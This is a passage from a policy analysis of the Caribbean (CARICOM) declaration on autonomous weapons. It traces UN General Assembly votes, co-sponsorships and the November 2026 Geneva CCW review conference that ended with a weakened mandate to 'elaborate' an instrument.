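| Ban on targeting people | None in the quotations | No | Yes | No |
| Meaningful human control | "Paramount" | "Paramount" (in Spanish) | Indispensable | "Critical" for legal and ethical duties |
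| Diversion | None in the quotations | No; mentions only the responsibility of armed groups | Yes, within the treaty demand | Yes, as a concern |
| Policing and borders | None in the quotations | No | Yes | No |
| Preferred forum | CCW and others | CCW and others | General Assembly and other "inclusive" forums | None named |

### What Port of Spain added

The CARICOM Declaration follows the Belén Communiqué in calling for a binding treaty, with prohibitions and regulations, to secure meaningful human control, and it also uses the same verb, "collaborate". Maritza Chan Valverde, Costa Rica's ambassador to the United Nations, both presented the new Communiqué in San José and spoke at the opening of the CARICOM conference in Port of Spain in September.

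Stop Killer Robots went further and credited the Declaration with "significant substantive contributions" to policy on autonomous weapons, mainly for its passages on diversion, domestic security and discrimination. The campaign helped organise the conference, so its praise needs checking against the other texts.

The claim holds up well on domestic security. The Ibero-American leaders wrote about war throughout, and mentioned non-state armed groups only to say that they must also answer for their actions. Their statement follows Belén closely, so it is decent evidence that Belén had nothing on smuggling or policing. Freetown does cover criminal networks, but it came seven months after Port of Spain and raises them in the preamble, whereas CARICOM included diversion in its description of the treaty it wanted. Only the Declaration mentions law enforcement and border security.

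Campaigners had already raised the subject. When states adopted the Belén text, Amnesty International's *More than 30 countries call for international legal controls on killer robots* (2023) warned about growing autonomy in police equipment, including systems that use data to predict crime. A Human Rights Watch researcher had raised policing and border control at the San José conference itself. CARICOM put the subject into a text that governments adopted and added its own concern, that criminals might use such weapons against the police. Caribbean officials were at least as worried about this as about police use of the weapons, which was the campaigners' main concern.

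The Declaration is less distinctive on discrimination, where it mainly adds a list of the grounds. Leaders in Santo Domingo had already noted that the UN's special rapporteur on racism was among those calling for a treaty. Delegates in Freetown wrote that new technologies could reinforce inequality and foster "prejudice, distrust and digital dehumanization".

The CARICOM Declaration adds a little on the capacity of small states. All the conferences called for cooperation with international organisations, universities and civil society. The Ibero-American leaders hoped to draw on these groups' expertise and support, while CARICOM explicitly asked for money and training.

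The biggest difference between the texts is the Declaration's ban on AWS that target people, which the campaign's list of contributions leaves out. The other three statements use the phrase "prohibitions and regulations", which leaves open what states would prohibit. UNA-UK took the phrase to suggest that the Belén states would like to ban systems that target humans. Perhaps many of them would, but a government could sign a statement with that wording and later argue for very few bans, which the Declaration makes somewhat harder.

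Here too CARICOM was adopting other people's proposals. In San José, Docherty (2023), in *Expert Panel on the Social and Humanitarian Impact of Autonomous Weapons*, had focused on weapons that target people and weapons that apply force without meaningful human control. The Declaration prohibits both. According to Human Rights Watch's *Statement to the Convention on Conventional Weapons GGE meeting* (2023), Austria and the State of Palestine had published working papers by March of that year recommending a ban on targeting people, and the Red Cross also wanted one. It was unusual, however, for a whole regional group to accept this ban. The Ibero-American leaders had not done so, and neither did ECOWAS, although its delegates had the Caribbean text as a model.

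### The voluntary alternative

By contrast, two other initiatives, both from 16 February 2023, did not propose a new treaty. The United States proposed a political declaration on military AI, which the State Department described as non-binding guidelines on "best practices for responsible use". The Netherlands issued a call to action at the end of a conference in The Hague that it had hosted with South Korea, and published a list of 57 countries that had endorsed the call, compared with the 33 that supported the Belén Communiqué.

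There is a reasonable case for this approach. Armed forces are going to use AI whatever the Geneva talks produce, and guidelines can influence how they test and supervise it now, without years of negotiation and ratification. Governments that would refuse a treaty may still accept guidelines, and those governments own the weapons. The Hague text also acknowledged a dilemma that treaty supporters tend not to discuss. An army may fall behind its enemies if it adopts AI too slowly, but adopting it too early may cause accidents.

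The article in Just Security, by contrast, argues against voluntary measures. It says they let governments that oppose new law look as though they are "doing something", and could even encourage investment in these weapons. It favors leaving the CCW and negotiating a treaty among willing states, as governments did for the bans on landmines and cluster munitions and, through the General Assembly, for the ban on nuclear weapons. It says such treaties can take 15 months or less.

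The precedents are less encouraging on participation. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, and no nuclear-armed state has joined the nuclear ban. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, November 2026) still described the United States and Russia as reluctant to accept a binding agreement on AWS.

A country can support both guidelines on responsible use and a treaty. The Netherlands sent an observer to San José a week after issuing its call to action, and from 2024 it led the drafting of possible treaty elements in the CCW expert group. For the Caribbean, however, guidelines are of little use, because the countries that make and export these weapons could stop following them at any time.

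## From Port of Spain to the Geneva review conference, October 2023 to November 2026

CARICOM took its Declaration to the United Nations four weeks after the Port of Spain conference. On 2 October 2023 Jamaica's ambassador, Wallace, told the First Committee that Caribbean states were joining the effort to negotiate a binding treaty. He acknowledged the work of the CCW but said the discussion had to become broader and more inclusive. He described a treaty that would prohibit "unpredictable or uncontrollable" AWS but left out the Declaration's other ban, on weapons that target people, which was its strictest demand.

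The same month, Guterres and the president of the Red Cross, Mirjana Spoljaric, jointly appealed for new international law on AWS. Stop Killer Robots quotes Guterres's call for states "to conclude by 2026 a legally binding instrument", a deadline he had set in July. Only governments could vote on such an instrument, and they moved more slowly.

### The first General Assembly resolution

On 22 December 2023 the General Assembly adopted resolution 78/241, its first on autonomous weapons, by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. In the preamble, members acknowledged the "important contribution" of several conferences that year, including the one Trinidad and Tobago had hosted in September. This is the clearest reference to the Declaration in a UN resolution, but it is indirect, since the preamble gives the conference's host and dates without mentioning the Declaration or CARICOM. The preamble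 also lists the Hague summit, which had produced a voluntary alternative to a treaty.

The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views, which led to CARICOM's late reply in 2024, and put the subject on the following year's agenda. It did not call for negotiations. Only Belarus, India, Mali and Russia voted against the resolution.

The request was modest, which explains much of the majority. The United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea voted yes. Three years later, two European Union diplomats named the same four countries among those resisting binding rules, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). The 152 votes are therefore a poor measure of support for the treaty CARICOM wanted.

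In Geneva, the CCW parties had agreed on 17 November to give the expert group up to 20 days of meetings over two years. Human Rights Watch (2024) reported that the group's task was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This mandate still did not settle whether the instrument would be a treaty.

### How Caribbean states voted

The table combines the UN roll call for resolution 78/241 with the co-sponsor lists in Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). Montserrat is missing because it has no UN seat.

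| State | Vote on 78/241, Dec 2023 | Co-sponsor, 2024 | Co-sponsor, 2025 | CCW party, Mar 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antigua and Barbuda | Did not vote | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bahamas | Did not vote | No | No | No |
| Barbados | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Belize | Did not vote | No | No | No |
| Dominica | Did not vote | No | No | No |
| Grenada | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Guyana | Yes | No | No | No |
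| Haiti | Yes | No | No | No |
| Jamaica | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Saint Kitts and Nevis | Did not vote | No | No | No |
| Saint Lucia | Yes | No | No | No |
| Saint Vincent and the Grenadines | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Suriname | Yes | No | No | No |
| Trinidad and Tobago | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Nine of the 14 voted yes and five did not vote. No Caribbean state abstained. A government that abstains, as China and Israel did, puts on record that it will neither support nor oppose a text, while one that does not vote records no position, often because no delegate is present. Missing this vote is weak evidence of doubt about a treaty. It took place on the Friday before Christmas, and the 26 UN members that missed it included Sierra Leone, which hosted a conference in favour of a treaty four months later.

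The five missing votes were still awkward for a group that had promised a unified stance three months earlier. In Port of Spain, Belize had urged its neighbours to help start negotiations, but it then did not vote on the first resolution about the subject. The missing votes did not change the result, though they could have in a closer vote.

The Assembly adopted its next resolution, 79/62, on 2 December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre names all 18 states that opposed it or abstained, and none belongs to CARICOM. Only nine of the 193 UN members did not vote, so at least five CARICOM states voted yes, and probably most of them did. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, a short online post, lists Grenada among five countries whose yes votes raised the total from 161 in the First Committee.

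Co-sponsorship is a better test of enthusiasm, because a government has to put its name to the draft before the vote. Only two CARICOM states co-sponsored in 2024 and two in 2025, and only Trinidad and Tobago did so both times. Kiribati, a Pacific island state with even fewer diplomats than most Caribbean countries, also co-sponsored in both years. No Caribbean government broke with the common position, but a few did most of the visible work.

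### Vienna and New York, 2024 and 2025

Austria, which led the group behind the Assembly resolutions, hosted a worldwide conference on the same subject as the regional ones, titled Humanity at the Crossroads, in Vienna on 29 and 30 April 2024. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2024) described the conference as a landmark and urged governments to heed Guterres's renewed call for new law by 2026.

Resolution 79/62 that December reflected more Caribbean concerns than its predecessor. The Assembly stressed its "near universal membership" and the need to help developing countries take part, both of which CARICOM had raised. In 2023 the Assembly had worried about weapons spreading to non-state actors; it now added "unauthorized recipients", which is close to the language used for arms diversion. Many other governments shared these concerns, so the changes cannot be attributed to CARICOM. The preamble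 no longer mentioned the Trinidad and Tobago conference because it listed only the latest conferences.

The Assembly also decided to hold two days of informal consultations in New York, open to every state, but it did not open negotiations. Stop Killer Robots blamed a small number of heavily armed states for demanding changes that narrowed the resolution, and said AWS needed a forum "accessible to all and blockable by none". No state has a veto in the General Assembly, however, so the sponsors could have put a stronger text to the vote and accepted a smaller majority. They chose wide support, and they drafted the resolution to complement the Geneva talks instead of competing with them.

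Ninety-six states attended the consultations on 12 and 13 May 2025. Guterres and Spoljaric repeated their appeal in video messages. According to Human Rights Watch (2025), most of the states that called for a treaty wanted to ban unpredictable AWS. Such a ban would cover half of the Declaration's list of prohibitions.

This was the inclusive forum CARICOM had asked for, yet UNODA's meeting page has no statement from CARICOM or any of its members. They may still have attended and spoken, because the page carries statements from only a small fraction of the 96. Costa Rica, Kiribati and Sierra Leone do have statements there. Costa Rica also gave the briefing in the session on regional conferences, where a Caribbean speaker would have had an obvious place.

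In November 2025 the First Committee approved another resolution by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, and the General Assembly adopted it in December as resolution 80/57. States called on the CCW parties to work towards completing their set of elements "with a view to future negotiation". They retreated on the New York track, encouraging "further exchanges" but arranging no further consultations. They also recorded Guterres's appeal as a call to "commence" negotiations, whereas in 2024 they had recorded it as a call to "urgently conclude" them.

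The First Committee voted again in autumn 2026, and Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports the result. Support in the committee had hardly moved in three years, from 161 to 156 to 163, and nearly every state that was going to vote for the resolutions had already done so.

### What CARICOM and Trinidad and Tobago did next

In its general statement to the First Committee in autumn 2025, CARICOM recalled the Declaration by name, although it inserted the word "Lethal" into the title, and strongly supported a binding instrument. Its reasons had changed since 2023, when Wallace warned about AWS reaching "criminal groups, gangs and terrorists". The 2025 passage on AWS had nothing about gangs. In it, CARICOM described the Caribbean as "far from the battlefields" where others may first use such weapons, and based its interest on small states' need for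 a stable legal order.

This is a respectable argument, but almost any small country could make it. CARICOM dropped the point about crime that had set the Declaration apart, though it discussed gun violence at length elsewhere in the same speech. In another statement that session, *First Committee*, Williams spoke for CARICOM on the UN's disarmament bodies. He mentioned autonomous systems only in passing and did not cite the Declaration.

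The hope at the workshop that the whole region would join the CCW went largely unmet. The one clear addition is Trinidad and Tobago, which joined in July 2024, a year after the workshop in its capital, and became the fifth CARICOM state in the convention. The CCW had about 126 parties in mid-2023 and 128 in November 2026, so unless some country withdrew, at most one other Caribbean state can have joined in that period.

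During the September 2023 conference, the Trinidad and Tobago Guardian reported that the Attorney General's office, with IMPACS and Soka Gakkai International, was leading work on a "zero-draft policy" to offer other governments. A zero draft is a rough text for negotiators to amend. Armour told reporters that the country would "punch above our weight". He also said there were no reports of autonomous weapons in Trinidad and Tobago and declined to predict when they might arrive.

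There is no public sign that the government had circulated a zero draft or brought a bill on AWS to parliament by November 2026. Armour may have underestimated how hard it is to legislate against weapons that nobody in the country owns while the police are busy with guns already in circulation. On 30 August, a week before the conference, police had found firearms made on a 3D printer, which supported his point about new technology but also gave the authorities a more immediate problem. The country did take diplomatic steps, with a yes vote, two co-sponsorships and accession to the CCW.

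### The road to the review conference

The CCW parties hold a large review conference every few years, and the one in November 2026 was the last realistic chance to open negotiations before Guterres's deadline. It was already too late to conclude a treaty by then. ThePrint reported in March that the Dutch chair of the expert group, In den Bosch, expected governments to miss the deadline. The draft before his group used the standard of "context appropriate human judgment and control", which is looser than the meaningful human control in the Declaration.

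In August Guterres and the Red Cross renewed their appeal, warning that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" (The Irish Times, *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, 2026). On 5 September the experts finished their work. New Vision's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described the result as a text by 128 countries defining these weapons, and a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. By then 76 states supported moving to negotiations, of which 70 were CCW parties, according to Human Rights Watch (2026).

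Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed that the review conference launch negotiations on a legally binding protocol, to be completed by 2028. A dozen states were willing to try for one year.

### Five days in Geneva, November 2026

Russia blocked the agenda as soon as the conference opened on Monday 16 November, in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Delegates got around the veto by talking informally. Stanciuc adds that Russia kept observers out, including the European Union. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines.

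Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a treaty, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Guterres urged the delegates by video to negotiate "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). Under the consensus rule, however, a single objector could block a treaty.

The best account of how the proposal shrank is by Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. He writes for a newsletter of Lex International, an advocacy group that wanted a treaty, but he gives the successive wordings, which matter more than his opinion of them:

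- By Thursday evening all the operative parts were in square brackets, the diplomats' mark for words not yet agreed. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate".
- On Friday afternoon the text became a "framework protocol" that would mostly specify and codify existing law. Hardly anyone seemed to know what a framework protocol was.
- Overnight the protocol turned into an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements".
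- At about two on Saturday morning the text still had the verb "negotiate" and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both.
- By half past three both had gone, and "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate".

Delegates told one another that the Russian team had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. If so, no wording about the treaty's content would have helped. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that supporters accepted the weak version because they feared leaving with nothing.

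The parties decided to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on autonomous weapons systems, and the expert group is to report in 2028. The decision leaves open whether the instrument will be a treaty, a set of guidelines or a mixture of the two.

Officials and campaigners disagreed about the mandate. The Swiss foreign ministry called it a significant step forward in a release reproduced by Ziegler (2026) in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. A Swiss ambassador had chaired the conference. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) reported that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, spoke of a "significant achievement" but allowed that the glass might be half empty. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered-down, and the Red Cross regretted the outcome.

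There was some progress, because the experts had been working on "elements of an instrument" since 2023 and now have to write the instrument itself. The critics are right about its binding force, the point that mattered most to CARICOM, because Russia or the United States can refuse again in 2028. A non-binding text would still have some value to the region. Wallace told the First Committee in 2023 that non-binding agreements had been of "tremendous assistance" against the illicit arms trade.

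No CARICOM member was among the seven proposers, and the main news reports of the week do not mention a Caribbean delegation. The five Caribbean states known to have joined the CCW could attend as parties, and the campaign's total of 98 may well include several of them. Most other Caribbean governments could have attended only as observers, the status Russia was contesting. Jones had urged non-members at the 2023 workshop to attend CCW meetings, but the events of that Monday suggest that attending as an observer may achieve little.

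### Stay in Geneva or move to New York?

The case for staying in the CCW is that the major military powers, including Russia, the United States, India and Israel, are parties to it, so a protocol they accepted would bind countries that build these weapons. A treaty without the United States, the source of many of the Caribbean's smuggled guns, might also leave out the most likely source of AWS diverted to the region.

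Treaties that leave out a major power can also lose members. ThePrint noted that several European states had recently withdrawn from the landmine ban because of the threat from Russia, which never joined it. Governments near a hostile army with AWS might leave an AWS treaty for the same reason.

All this holds only if the powers inside the CCW eventually agree to something binding. By November 2026 they had had 12 years to do so, and Russia would not accept even the verb "negotiate".

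The case for the General Assembly is that no state has a veto there, every independent CARICOM state has a seat, and crime and policing are open for discussion. Caribbean states have already used the Assembly to negotiate the nuclear ban treaty. Wallace said that CARICOM states had played a leading role in that treaty and that the "paralysis" of the older nuclear treaty's meetings showed why the ban was needed. Nearly the same reasoning applies to AWS.

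The Assembly's record gives some reason for caution. Since 2023 its members have passed resolutions by huge majorities but used none of them to start negotiations. A resolution to start them would lose the support of Britain, Japan and others that voted for the milder texts, though the 98 states counted in Geneva would still be a majority of the UN's 193 members. Caribbean governments would also have to be present to vote, as Belize and the Bahamas were not in December 2023.

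A less familiar option is available within the CCW itself. Stop Killer Robots (2026) explains that, under Article 8, any party can propose a new protocol in writing, and the Secretary-General then asks the other parties for their views. If a majority (at least 65) agrees, he must convene a negotiating conference open to all states, including those outside the convention. The 70 parties that supported negotiations in September would be enough if they were all willing to agree formally despite opposition from Russia and the United States. The five Caribbean parties could help reach the threshold, and the whole region could attend. Concluding the conference would be harder than convening it, however, because the objectors could also attend and insist on consensus.
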